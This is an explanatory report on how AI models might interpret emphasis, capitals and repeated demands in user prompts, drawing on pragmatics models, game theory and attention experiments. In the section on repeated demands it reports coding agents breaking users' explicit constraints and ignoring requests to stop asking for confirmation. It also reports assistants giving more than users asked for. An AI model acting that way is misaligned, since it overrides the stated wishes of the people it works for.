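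So the user probably doesn't mean the limit literally, but the message is still strong evidence that they care about brevity. The most likely possibility, with a probability of about one half, is that they care a lot about brevity and would be happy with three sentences. The probability that they were trying to convey a length is only about one in six.

If the user instead writes "three sentences", the same calculation gives a 78% chance that they want exactly three and a 53% chance that brevity is a high priority. Many users want three sentences, so the assistant has little reason to look for another explanation of the request.

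### When the literal reading wins

The literal reading does badly in this example mainly because so few users want one sentence. If the other two lengths keep the same ratio to each other, one sentence becomes the most likely length once its prior passes about 10%, and more likely than the other two combined above about 13.5%. With a prior of 20%, the probabilities after a user asks for "one sentence" are 62% for one sentence and 28% and 10% for the other two lengths.

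These changes in the prior are so small that an assistant could easily be unsure whether 5% or 15% of the people who ask for summaries need a single sentence, yet the answer determines whether it should believe the limit. Its conclusion about priority changes much less. With the prior at 20%, the chance of high priority after "one sentence" is 88%, close to the 83% in the original example.

The probability also depends on the user's likely goal. Suppose only 5% of users want one sentence, as before, but the assistant is 90% sure that this user is trying to convey a length. The chance of an exact limit is then 68%. This is one way to represent the effect of adding "it has to fit on the agenda". The explanation makes it more likely that the user means the number literally, and it raises the prior for one sentence, since agendas have little room.

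None of these probabilities settles how long the summary should be, which also depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### Inferring the exaggeration directly

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues object that a speaker's motives are often hard to list. A teacher who ironically calls a struggling pupil "really sharp" may be joking, venting frustration or testing how closely the head teacher is listening. Their model, (RSA)², leaves the motive out and infers a rhetorical strategy, such as literal speech, hyperbole, understatement or irony.

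Each strategy r has a function f that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a meaning m fits the words u in context c. The function takes the place of truth in the literal listener:

L0(m | c, u, r) ∝ f_r(c, m, u) × P(m | c)

For prices, the hyperbole function is 1 if the stated price is more than 10 dollars above the real one, and close to zero otherwise. The model then computes the speaker and the pragmatic listener as before for each strategy, and averages the results, weighting each strategy by its probability given the words.

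On the price data, (RSA)² did slightly worse than the model of Kao and colleagues, with an average error of 4.7 percentage points against 4.4. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues attribute this to treating all the strategies as equally likely, which gave too much weight to understatement when a buyer said that a kettle cost 51 dollars. On remarks about the weather, such as "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, (RSA)² did slightly better, with an error of 12.3 points against 12.8. For those remarks, however, the researchers trained a small neural network on people's interpretations to provide the function f, and took the probability of irony from people's ratings. This extra human data may partly explain the better result.

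Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues prove that any model with goals, like that of Kao and colleagues, can be rewritten as a version of (RSA)² with suitable functions. The practical difference between the two approaches is the information that someone has to supply.

Applying (RSA)² to the bus summary would require the probability that the user is exaggerating, which is most of what the assistant is trying to find out. "One sentence" means one under the literal strategy and three or ten under hyperbole, so the chance of an exact limit is the probability assigned to the literal strategy. If the two strategies are assigned equal probability, that chance is 50%, whether one user in twenty or one in two wants a single sentence. The model also doesn't estimate priority unless someone adds it as part of the meaning.

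A language model could supply the missing probability. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 50 short scenes, half of them ironic. The model gave irony an average probability of 0.88 for the ironic remarks, but it gave the literal strategy only 0.55 for the sincere ones. An assistant this suspicious of sincere speakers would often treat real limits as weaker than the user meant. Mistral-7B is small and well behind current assistants, so these figures are more useful for showing a risk of the method than for estimating how today's systems would do.

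### Longer and rarer intensifiers

Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, use an RSA model to explain why some intensifiers seem stronger than others. They make the deliberately extreme assumption that intensifiers add nothing to the literal meaning. "Very expensive" and "phenomenally expensive" both mean only that the price is above some threshold θ, which the listener has to infer separately for each phrase:

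L0(price | u, θ) ∝ P(price) if the price is above θ, and 0 otherwise

"Phenomenally" takes more effort to say than "very" because it is longer and harder to bring to mind. A sensible speaker makes the extra effort only if the easier phrase would not do, so a listener who hears "phenomenally" infers a more extreme price. When Bennett and Goodman simulated three phrases with effort set at 1, 5 and 10, the phrases that took more effort came to stand for higher prices.

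They then asked 30 people to estimate the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers from descriptions containing 40 different intensifiers. People gave higher prices for longer and rarer words, with each extra syllable adding roughly 9% on average. In another experiment, 30 people ranked phrases such as "utterly beautiful" and "quite beautiful" by strength, and again put longer and rarer words higher. However, length and rarity explained only 1.5% of the variation in the price estimates, compared with 18% in the rankings. Most of the variation in prices came from differences between people and between objects.

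Bennett and Goodman acknowledge that a word's rarity may result from its strength rather than cause it. People have fewer occasions to describe extreme things, so they may use the strongest words less often.

Nouwen (2024), in *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers*, gives evidence that the effort of saying a word cannot be the whole explanation. He asked 61 people what temperature they would expect on a spring day in New York if someone called it "horribly warm", "pleasantly warm" and so on, with 24 adverbs in all. People expected higher temperatures when the adverb came from a negative adjective than when it came from a positive one, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between how positive the adjective was and the expected temperature. Nouwen argues that extremes are usually unpleasant, so a word for something bad suggests an extreme. "Horribly" and "pleasantly"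 both have three syllables, so length cannot account for the difference between them.

An assistant should therefore consider which intensifier a user chose. A "brutally short" summary should probably be shorter than a "pleasantly short" one. Bennett and Goodman's account may also extend to other kinds of emphasis, though they did not test any. If emphasis is informative because it takes effort, a user who types a demand twice has given more evidence than one who pressed caps lock.

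### From one request to a lasting preference

Kao and colleagues modelled speakers who describe the world. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) applies RSA to speakers who want to influence what a listener does. The speaker is a guide who knows which mushrooms are worth picking and wants the listener to pick good ones. She can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "spots are worth one point". The listener infers what she values from what she says.

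Whether the guide should give tourists an instruction or a description depends on how long they will have to manage without her. An instruction works well for the mushrooms in front of them, while a description will still be useful in the next patch. When 99 people played the guide, they mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions to those who would go on to others. A listener can therefore use the form of a message to judge how widely it applies. Similarly, "one sentence" is an instruction and may apply only to the current summary, whereas "I hate long answers" describes a preference and gives the assistant good reason to keep later answers short too.

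Sumers and colleagues found that a listener who inferred both the guide's values and how far ahead she was thinking would earn an average of 0.94 points on future choices, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. Listeners who made a fixed assumption about how far ahead she was thinking did worse than the one who inferred it.

The wording of a request can reveal more than the action it asks for. In the model in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), a speaker's preferences affect her words both directly and through the action she has in mind. "ONE sentence. I mean it" and "one sentence if you can" both ask for one sentence, so an assistant that considered only the requested action would learn the same thing from each.

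The mushroom experiment also tested whether people exaggerate. A guide who cares only about what the tourist picks does best to overstate, for example by saying that spots are worth two points when they are worth one. The participants regularly chose the weaker, true statement instead. An assistant that expected every user to exaggerate for effect would therefore discount some limits that users mean exactly. But the participants were choosing from drop-down menus and had no reason to be frustrated, so they may have been more careful than someone whose last two requests for a short answer had failed.

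### Where the numbers would come from

Sixty people were enough to measure the priors for three household objects, but an assistant receives requests of every kind. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes collecting such background knowledge from people as expensive and cumbersome. Records of past conversations would help only partly, because they show what users asked for and received, but usually not whether someone who asked for one sentence would have been just as happy with three.

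Another difficulty is that the result depends on which messages the user is assumed to choose from. The worked example allowed only three, but a real user could also have written "Keep it short, that matters most". Suppose this fourth message takes as much effort to write as the others and is true exactly when brevity is a high priority. The chance of high priority after "one sentence" then falls from 83% to 77%, because users who want to convey priority can do so more directly. A longer list could move the figure further in either direction.

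Researchers have tried using language models to write the list of alternatives. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues generated 50 for each of their scenes and found that many were literal paraphrases of what the speaker meant. Because the speaker had so many good ways to convey the same meaning, the choice of one was weak evidence, and most of the pragmatic listener's advantage came from the priors. Tsvilodub and colleagues had better results. Across three case studies, language models proposed alternatives and made intuitive judgments about them well, but were weaker at theoretical judgments, such as which of Grice's maxims a remark breaks. In the study of implied meanings, a program that combined these steps chose the intended meaning more often than the same language model did when asked directly. The improvement was mostly in the weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, and not in GPT-4o.

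The model also assumes that speakers choose their words sensibly. Sumers and colleagues point out that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong conclusions, and *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model* (2015) acknowledges the criticism that RSA predicts unrealistic speaker behaviour. In the worked example α was 1, which makes users rather careless, and some even wrote "one sentence" to convey that brevity did not matter. If α is 3, they choose more carefully, and the chance that brevity is a high priority for a user who writes "one sentence" rises from 83% to 98%. The chance that the user wants exactly one sentence rises only from 25% to 26%.

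Habit has the opposite effect. If one user in ten writes "one sentence" on every request, regardless of what they want, and the rest behave as in the original example, the chance of high priority falls from 83% to 63%.

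## Why do people overstate and repeat demands, and when does emphasis stop being informative?

People insist on a demand because they care about it, but also because they are annoyed, copied a prompt from a website, or have always talked that way. The RSA model leaves out most of these reasons because it assumes that people choose their words for the effect on a listener. Each explanation below fits a user who writes "ONE sentence. I mean it", but each suggests something different about what the user wants.

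| Why the user insists | What it suggests about the demand | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| The demand matters | High priority, perhaps a hard constraint | The user's other demands carry no emphasis |
| Frustration | The user still wants it, though perhaps no more strictly than before | The last reply fell short |
| Compensation for a listener who tends not to comply | The user may want less than the words demand | Assistants often get this wrong |
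| Competition with other instructions | Its author wants it to win, whatever its real importance | Several people have added rules to one prompt |
| A copied prompt | Little about the present task | The wording suits another task or an older model |
| Personal or cultural style | No more than the plain request would | The same person insists on everything |

A precise limit can be misleading when a user sets it to compensate for an assistant's habits. Suppose an assistant usually writes three times as much as people ask for. A user who wants three sentences learns to ask for one. If a better assistant then follows the same request exactly, the user gets one sentence instead of three.

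Users have had reason to learn to overstate their demands. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. In 45% of their turns, the assistants gave users more than they had reasonably asked for. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so newer assistants may do this less, but people who learned to overstate in response may still do so.

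### Repeating a demand after the assistant breaks it

When a user repeats a demand that the assistant broke, it shows both that the last reply failed and that the user thought the point was worth another message, when they could have put up with the reply or left. One participant in the *MonitrLLM* study gave up after a long coding session because troubleshooting had become "too much work". Many people try several times before giving up, since conversations that participants reported as failures contained 6.1 user messages on average, compared with 3.1 for successful ones.

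A user who emphatically repeats a demand may be about to give up. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, students' frustrated messages to ChatGPT often used capitals and repetition ("THis IS NOT rght"), and such messages were among the strongest predictors that a student would stop engaging. The study grouped all frustrated messages together, so it does not show whether messages with capitals predicted this any better than plain complaints.

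Shaikh and colleagues distinguished reformulations, in which a user rephrases an earlier message, from repairs, in which the user directly corrects a misunderstanding. GPT-4o-mini labelled 5% of user messages as reformulations and 18% as repairs. In conversations where a person played the assistant, the figures were 4% and 3%, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. One example of a repair is "Just give me the story, nothing else", sent after a reply that went beyond the request. The user is probably objecting to the particular extras in that reply, even though "nothing else" literally rules out any addition.

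Users who try to fix a misunderstanding often have to try again. In WildChat, the chance that a user message tried to fix a misunderstanding was initially 12%, but it rose to 30% if the previous user message had also tried to fix one. Difficult tasks and fussy users could explain part of the increase.

Developers have similar trouble with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their behalf. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. In 38% of these, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them not to. Only 9% of the episodes were visibly resolved, and 91% of those needed an explicit correction from the developer. These findings show that repeating a constraint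 can be a sensible response to experience, though they don't measure how often agents break constraints overall, because the researchers counted only problems that developers complained about.

Many follow-up messages, however, have little to do with unmet demands. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports a reformulation rate of 44.4% in chat with an AI assistant for creative work, compared with 33.1% in an ordinary gallery search. Most of the chat reformulations came from users who wanted to adjust a result they had seen, with requests such as "make it bluer". In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users of coding agents interrupted or pushed back in about half of all turns, yet a language model that rated the sessions for success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100. A correction often concerns one detail of a job that is otherwise going reasonably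 well.

Estimates of dissatisfaction depend heavily on what researchers count. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and classed 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards as feedback, which was rarely positive. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them, and only about 18% of 824 user messages came straight after such a reply. An assistant needs to know what share of repeated demands follow a failure, which neither figure shows.

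*TRACE* (2026) describes a system that automatically looks for signs of user dissatisfaction. It gives a thumbs-down a weight of 1.0 and indirect signs, including repetition, a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. It multiplies each weight by its confidence in the sign and investigates further if the highest result is at least 0.7. Because the system doesn't add the results together, signs with a weight of 0.5 can never reach that threshold, however many there are. If repeats had the lower weight, a user could patiently ask for the same thing five times without triggering an investigation.

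### When a repeated preference becomes a hard constraint

In *MAESTRO*, Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) give a cinema-booking chatbot an explicit rule for interpreting repetition. The chatbot, also called MAESTRO, keeps a list of the user's preferences and marks each one hard or soft. Words like "must", "only" and "need" indicate a hard preference, while "prefer", "ideally" and "want" indicate a soft one. Ambiguous cases count as soft. If the user restates a soft preference without a hedging word, the chatbot is instructed to upgrade it to hard.

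Suppose a user says "ideally an evening showing" and later just "an evening showing". Under the rule, MAESTRO would upgrade the soft preference to a requirement and hide every showing at another time, instead of only sorting or highlighting the options. If the upgrade is a mistake, the user can undo it with a "Show All" button.

The rule makes most sense when a user restates a preference after an offer that conflicts with it. If the chatbot suggests a matinee with better seats and the user replies "An evening showing", the user has considered an alternative and turned it down. But this is still limited evidence of a hard constraint. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of people who prefer evenings would accept nothing else. Suppose also that 80% of this inflexible group, and 30% of the more flexible people, would flatly restate the preference after such an offer. The chance that someone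 who restates it has a hard constraint is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.21), or 53%.

In other situations, the restatement is even weaker evidence. People often drop "ideally" the second time because they have already been polite once. MAESTRO's chatbot also asks about preferences at each stage of the booking, so a user may repeat one only because the chatbot asked. People who rarely hedge will also trigger the rule more often than people who hedge everything, even if they care equally.

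With voice input, the user may be repeating something the system misheard. Several of Lee and colleagues' participants complained about inaccurate speech recognition. For earlier conversational systems, *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists "I said, ..." and a low confidence score from the speech recogniser as possible signs of dissatisfaction. If a user says "evening" twice because the system heard "even", the repetition isn't evidence of how flexible they are.

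In an experiment with 33 people, MAESTRO left an average of 0.27 hard preferences unmet per booking, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary chatbot when people typed and 0.42 when they spoke. This only indirectly supports the restatement rule. The researchers gave participants their preferences in writing, with "need" for hard ones and "prefer" for soft ones, and did not separately test how accurately the system extracted them. MAESTRO also had a different screen layout and helped users back out of dead ends.

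### How much one MUST is worth

Suppose that 30% of a user's demands are important. The user writes MUST on 90% of the important demands and 10% of the minor ones. When an assistant sees a MUST, Bayes' rule gives:

P(important | MUST) = (0.90 × 0.30) / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70) ≈ 0.79

A second user has the same mix of demands but writes MUST on 95% of the important ones and 80% of the minor ones:

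P(important | MUST) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.34

The second user writes MUST on important demands more often than the first does, but the second user's MUST hardly changes the assistant's estimate of whether a demand is important. How much the word changes that estimate depends on how much more likely the user is to write it on an important demand than on a minor one. The first user is nine times as likely to do so, and the second only about 1.2 times.

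An assistant cannot learn much from what the second user emphasises, but it can still learn something from their plain demands. When this user leaves out MUST, the chance that the demand is important falls from 30% to about 10%. However, only about 15% of their demands are plain.

An assistant usually doesn't know which kind of user it has. If the two kinds are equally common, one MUST raises the chance that a demand is important to 47%. The rest of the prompt helps the assistant tell the two kinds apart, because the first user writes MUST on 34% of all demands and the second on 84.5%. If eight of a prompt's ten demands have a MUST, the second user is about 80 times as likely as the first to have written it, assuming that each demand is important or minor independently of the others.

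Repetition within one message can also mislead an assistant. If the assistant treated the first user's two MUSTs on the same demand as independent evidence, it would raise the chance that the demand is important to 97%. But if this user always writes the word twice when they use it, the second MUST adds no evidence and the chance stays at 79%. Users may also repeat a request because of layout. Someone who pastes in the council document might put "one sentence" both before and after it so that the request does not get lost.

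### Habit, copied prompts and personal style

People quickly settle into their own ways of making requests. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. They separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it, such as "Please" or "I need". Among long-term users, the number of different tasks kept growing by about two for every three sessions, but the number of different types of wording levelled off at between two and four after about five sessions.

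People tended to keep using words from their early sessions. Long-term users who had written "should" in one of their first five sessions used it in 14% of later ones, compared with 0.6% for everyone else. The letter "b", included for comparison, was only about twice as common among people who had used it early. The study did not measure capitals or absolute words, but writing "MUST" can probably become a habit in the same way.

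Habitual wording may still describe a real preference. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who added "simple words only in 60 words" to a question about customer service and to a request to explain a long article, and who asked for a story in "simple words only 100 words". The user changed the word limit for the story but apparently wanted simple words every time, so an assistant would be wrong to ignore the phrase just because it recurs. A line like "This is VERY important to my career", pasted above every request, is much less useful because it adds no preference the assistant could act on.

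Emphasis is even weaker evidence of what a user wants when the user copied the prompt from someone else. "NEVER use bullet points" may have been written by someone preparing scripts for a newsreader. A user who copies that prompt for its opening paragraph and uses it to compare bus timetables may not have noticed the line. The emphasis reflects the original writer's needs, although the user did choose to send the prompt.

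Zhu and colleagues also found that users did not become more alike with experience. On a scale where identical wording scores 0, the average distance between different users was about 0.156, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one person's successive messages. An assistant can therefore learn more by comparing a user's emphasis with that user's other messages than with an average user's messages.

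Questionnaires present a similar difficulty, because some people tend to choose the ends of a rating scale whatever the question. Survey researchers call this extreme response style, and it varies between countries as well as between individuals. One person's "strongly agree" may express no more than another person's "agree". However, a national average is a poor basis for discounting a particular user's words, because people from the same country differ and an assistant may only be guessing where the user comes from.

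### Why emphasis inflates

Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send and affects the outcome only through what the receiver concludes from it. Capitals come close to this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs in order to act. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The message is more informative when their preferences are more similar. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can disclose everything if the two want exactly the same thing, but the receiver learns nothing from the message if their interests are directly opposed.

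A user and an assistant are usually close to the first extreme, because neither benefits from a summary that is too long. But if training has left the assistant inclined to write long answers, there is a conflict much like the one in the model. People who write instructions in the same prompt can also have competing aims. If a company's lawyer adds "ALWAYS include the disclaimer" and a designer adds "NEVER exceed 50 words", each has a reason to make their own rule sound more important than the other's.

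Sobel and Crawford's receiver knows about the conflict and allows for it, so exaggeration does not fool them on average. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) explains why senders still inflate their language. In its model, some receivers take the message literally, while others work out how much the sender has inflated it. Its examples include share recommendations, students' grades and reference letters. It cites evidence that financial analysts make overoptimistic recommendations and that these deceive some investors.

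A simple case shows how inflation can grow. Suppose a demand deserves 5 points of attention, but its author wants readers to give it 6 on average. If half the readers are credulous, the author should claim 7. The credulous readers will give it 7 points and the others 5, which averages 6. If only one reader in ten is credulous, the author has to claim 15 to get the same average. In general:

claimed importance = true importance + (extra attention wanted / share of credulous readers)

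As more readers learn to discount emphasis, an author who wants extra attention has to exaggerate more. A developer who writes one prompt for several models may face this problem if some respond more strongly to capitals than others.

In this example, a reader who knows the formula can still work out the true importance, because the author can always claim a higher number. Ordinary emphasis has less room to increase, since "never" is already at the end of its scale and a MUST in capitals is hard to outdo. Kartik finds in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that some senders with different information send the same highest messages. Much the same happens with the user who writes MUST on 95% of important demands and 80% of minor ones, since nearly all of the demands are at the top of the scale.

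### A documented case: Claude Code's system prompt

Readers of chat logs can rarely tell why someone chose emphatic wording, but developers sometimes explain why they chose theirs. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) describes how the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for its newer models. The old prompt gave "particularly strong guidance that might not always be true" because the company wanted to prevent the worst mistakes, such as deleting files.

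One such rule required the agent to write no comments in code by default, and limited any comment to "one short line max". Anthropic knew that this was wrong for some requests, since complicated code might need a longer explanation and users might have their own preferences. But earlier models often wrote incorrect comments, so the company accepted a rule that was too strict. Anthropic has since replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has.

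The company also repeated some instructions, because earlier models sometimes needed to be given an instruction more than once, or followed instructions at the end of their input more readily than those at the start. Some guidance on tools therefore appeared in both the system prompt and the tools' own descriptions. This repetition did not mean that the guidance was especially important.

The people who wrote this rule knew what they wanted and deliberately asked for something stricter to compensate. A newer model that followed the old rule literally could leave out a useful comment that they would have welcomed. Anthropic also found requests with conflicting instructions, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The capitals do not establish that the second instruction should take priority.

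Anthropic reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the cuts. That is good evidence that the newer models did not need most of the old prompt, but it does not isolate the effect of strong wording, because the company also moved instructions on code review and verification into separate files. The evaluations also may not measure whether users got the comments they wanted.

Users' habits can similarly outlast the problem that caused them. But Zhu and colleagues found that people began trying new wording again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so some users may drop old precautions when a model is noticeably different.

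### Keeping emphasis informative

Emphasis is more informative when something discourages people from using it on minor demands. Sending a message again is therefore more informative than pressing caps lock, which takes almost no effort. Many people also dislike lying, even when it would help them, which discourages them from giving false reasons. Such deterrents don't eliminate exaggeration, though. Kartik finds inflated language however strong the deterrent to lying is, although its strength affects the amount of inflation.

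Limiting how many demands a user can mark as essential also makes each mark more informative. Suppose the user with the 95% and 80% rates has ten demands, three of them important. On average, they will write MUST on between eight and nine. If a form let them mark only three as essential, and they chose badly so that only two of those were important, a marked demand would still have a 67% chance of being important, about twice the chance for one with a MUST. The limit would cause its own errors when someone had five essential demands.

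People can also agree on what the words mean. Everyday speech draws only a loose distinction between "must" and "should". *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), known as RFC 2119, defines these and similar words for the technical documents that specify how the internet works. MUST means an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that readers can depart from the instruction for valid reasons, but only after carefully weighing the consequences. MAY means that something is truly optional.

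In the code, Bradner tells authors to use these words "with care and sparingly", and to reserve MUST for what systems need to work together or to limit harmful behaviour. He specifically warns against using it to impose a preferred method that isn't necessary. The capitals therefore indicate a defined level of requirement rather than an author's irritation.

Most people who write to an assistant have never agreed to this code, and other systems define the words differently. MAESTRO's instructions, for example, list "should" as a sign of a hard preference, whereas RFC 2119 allows exceptions to it. A user can avoid the confusion by defining a word in the prompt: "MUST means I can't use the answer without it." The definition only helps if the user reserves the word for requirements that meet it.

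## What do capital letters and words like MUST do to a language model?

Emphasis can change what a language model writes without the model drawing any conclusion about the user. Asking for "ONE sentence" could produce a shorter summary because the model infers that the user cares about length, or just because a word in capitals has a stronger effect on what it writes next, and the summary might be the same in both cases.

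The two possibilities would lead to different behavior if one user saved MUST for important demands and another wrote it on nearly everything. A model that treats the word as evidence would give the first user's MUST more weight, while one that merely reacts to the word would treat both users alike, and would react just as strongly to a MUST that someone had copied from a website. Experiments on capitals and attention measure how strongly a model reacts, but don't show what it infers.

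### How capitals enter the calculation

A language model handles text as numbered tokens, and "one" and "ONE" normally have different numbers. The model has to learn from training that they are the same word and what the capitals add.

Attention is the step that determines how much each token affects the processing of the others. For the token it is working on, the model calculates a score for each token it can draw on. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

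weight of token j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all the tokens)

The model mixes information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. It repeats this in many layers, each with several "heads" that calculate their own weights. Because the weights add up to 1, a token can gain attention only if others lose some. If "ONE" gets more attention in the request for a bus summary, the warning about old cost figures could get less.

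### Capitals attract attention

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* by changing only the letter case of test questions. They tested 13 open models, nine text-only and four that also take images. They emphasised the correct answer, wherever it appeared in the prompt, rather than an instruction. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the right option might be in capitals and the others in ordinary type.

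Seven of the text models answer without a reasoning phase. In all seven, and on all three of the main text tests, capitals increased the share of attention that went to the correct answer. They also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, as the percentages of correct answers show:

| Model | Ordinary type | Right answer in capitals | Right answer in alternating case |
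|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 14.5 | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.9 | 32.2 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.5 | 30.0 | 18.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.8 | 44.6 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1 | 40.9 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 44.2 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.1 |

Capitals added about 8 points on average, but the models could have gained these points without understanding the questions any better, since a student who was guessing would also be tempted by the only option in capitals. On SQuADv2, where a model writes its own answer after reading a passage, four of the seven models gave the exact answer as often as before, and the other three improved by less than two points. Mistral-7B's attention to the answer rose from 1.2% to 3.3%, but its rate of exact answers stayed at 21.2%.

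Alternating case, as in "eLeCtRiC", is even clearer evidence that a model can pay more attention to a word without using it better. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Llama-3.1-8B put 3.4% of its attention on the correct answer in ordinary type, 4.4% in capitals and 5.3% in alternating case. Its accuracy rose from 73% in ordinary type to 84% with capitals, but fell to 44% with alternating case. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the odd spelling attracts attention but makes the word harder for the model to process.

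Part of the increase in attention may come from how Dillitzer and colleagues measured it. They describe adding up the attention on all the tokens in the answer, and unusual lettering tends to split a word into more tokens. A word split into four tokens could therefore receive more attention than the same word as one token without being more important to the model. The researchers reply that the results were similar across models that split text differently, but each of those models is likely to split "eLeCtRiC", so the similarity does not rule this explanation out.

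They also attribute the effect to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. This is plausible, since writers often capitalise what matters. But all seven models had also gone through instruction training, and the experiment included no versions without it, so the effect could have come from either stage.

### Capitals need a plain background

In a smaller experiment, Dillitzer and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 sentences with no special meaning and asked which word it had focused on most. They had chosen a target word in each sentence beforehand. The model named that word 12.6% of the time when the sentence was in ordinary type and 92.6% of the time when only the target word was in capitals. The rate fell to 35% when the surrounding words were in alternating case and to 10.8% when the entire sentence was in capitals.

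The model may not be able to observe its own attention and could simply have named the word that looked different, but the result still shows that it detects the contrast. A message typed entirely in capitals has no such contrast, so "ONE sentence" should single out the number far better than "ONE SENTENCE AND DON'T FORGET THE COSTS".

This resembles the way a sensible listener discounts emphasis from someone who emphasises everything, but the model's response may not depend on any judgement about the speaker. Emphasis may just stand out less when there is little contrast within the message. To test whether a model discounts habitual emphasis, researchers would have to keep that contrast the same and vary the information the model has about the user's habits.

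Misplaced emphasis can also do harm. When everything except the correct answer was in capitals, all seven models did worse on both multiple-choice tests, by between 0.6 and 10.3 points. Some of this loss probably comes from the capitals themselves, since putting the entire prompt in capitals also lowered most scores slightly. For the four models that take images, capitalising only the name of an object in the description of a picture reduced their attention to the picture as a whole by between 4% and 23%.

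One result is a reason not to read too much into small improvements. Capitals raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on a set of programming problems from 11.9% to 17.0%, but so did putting the entire prompt in lower case, which emphasises nothing.

### Do models that reason first ignore capitals?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Dillitzer and colleagues tested two such models on text, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, and found that letter case made almost no difference to their attention or accuracy. They suggest this is because a model that reasons first works with the meaning of the text and drops details of its appearance.

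Their data give this idea little support. They measured attention before the model produced its first token, so it had not yet done any reasoning that could reduce the effect. The two models also paid very little attention to the answer even without capitals. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's share on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.6% to 0.9% with capitals, a small change in percentage points but an increase of about 50%. Llama-3.1-8B's share rose from 3.4% to 4.4%, an increase of only about 30%.

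The accuracy figures are no more helpful. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 3.7% and gpt-oss-20B scored 0.3%, although random guessing would score about 10% because most questions have ten options. Scores that low suggest a problem with the test, such as a program that could not find the answer in the model's output or stopped the model before it had finished. If nearly every answer is marked wrong when the prompt is in ordinary type, the test can hardly show whether capitals reduce accuracy and is unlikely to show whether they improve it.

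So we don't know whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to capitals. It could make the model more sensitive if the reasoning includes a long discussion of what the user meant by them. Results from the seven models without reasoning don't settle the question for current assistants either, because those models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much smaller.

### Marking importance without changing the words

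*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) describes SpotLight, a system that lets users show what matters without relying on wording or typography. The user marks a passage, and SpotLight ensures that the passage gets at least a certain share of the model's attention.

SpotLight first measures the share that the marked passage already receives. If this is below a target, which the researchers set at 10%, it adds the following amount to the attention score of every token in the passage:

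log(target share / current share)

Suppose a marked instruction gets 2% of the attention and the target is 10%. SpotLight multiplies the weight of each of its tokens by 10 / 2, or five. The instruction then has 10 units of attention against 98 for everything else, so after the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, it has 10 / 108, or about 9.3%. If the instruction already had 12%, SpotLight would leave its weights unchanged. Capitals have no target, and nothing turns off their effect when the instruction already has enough attention.

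Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven models with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. On average, the models met every requirement in 43% of prompts without SpotLight and 51% with it. The gain was 11 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 6 for the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained 9.

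On another test, using SpotLight to increase the model's attention to instructions helped most with requirements about structure, such as templates and punctuation. It did not improve performance on requirements such as being helpful or supportive, which the researchers suggest depend more on the model's underlying abilities. If a model writes clumsy summaries, emphasizing the word "elegant" probably won't improve them.

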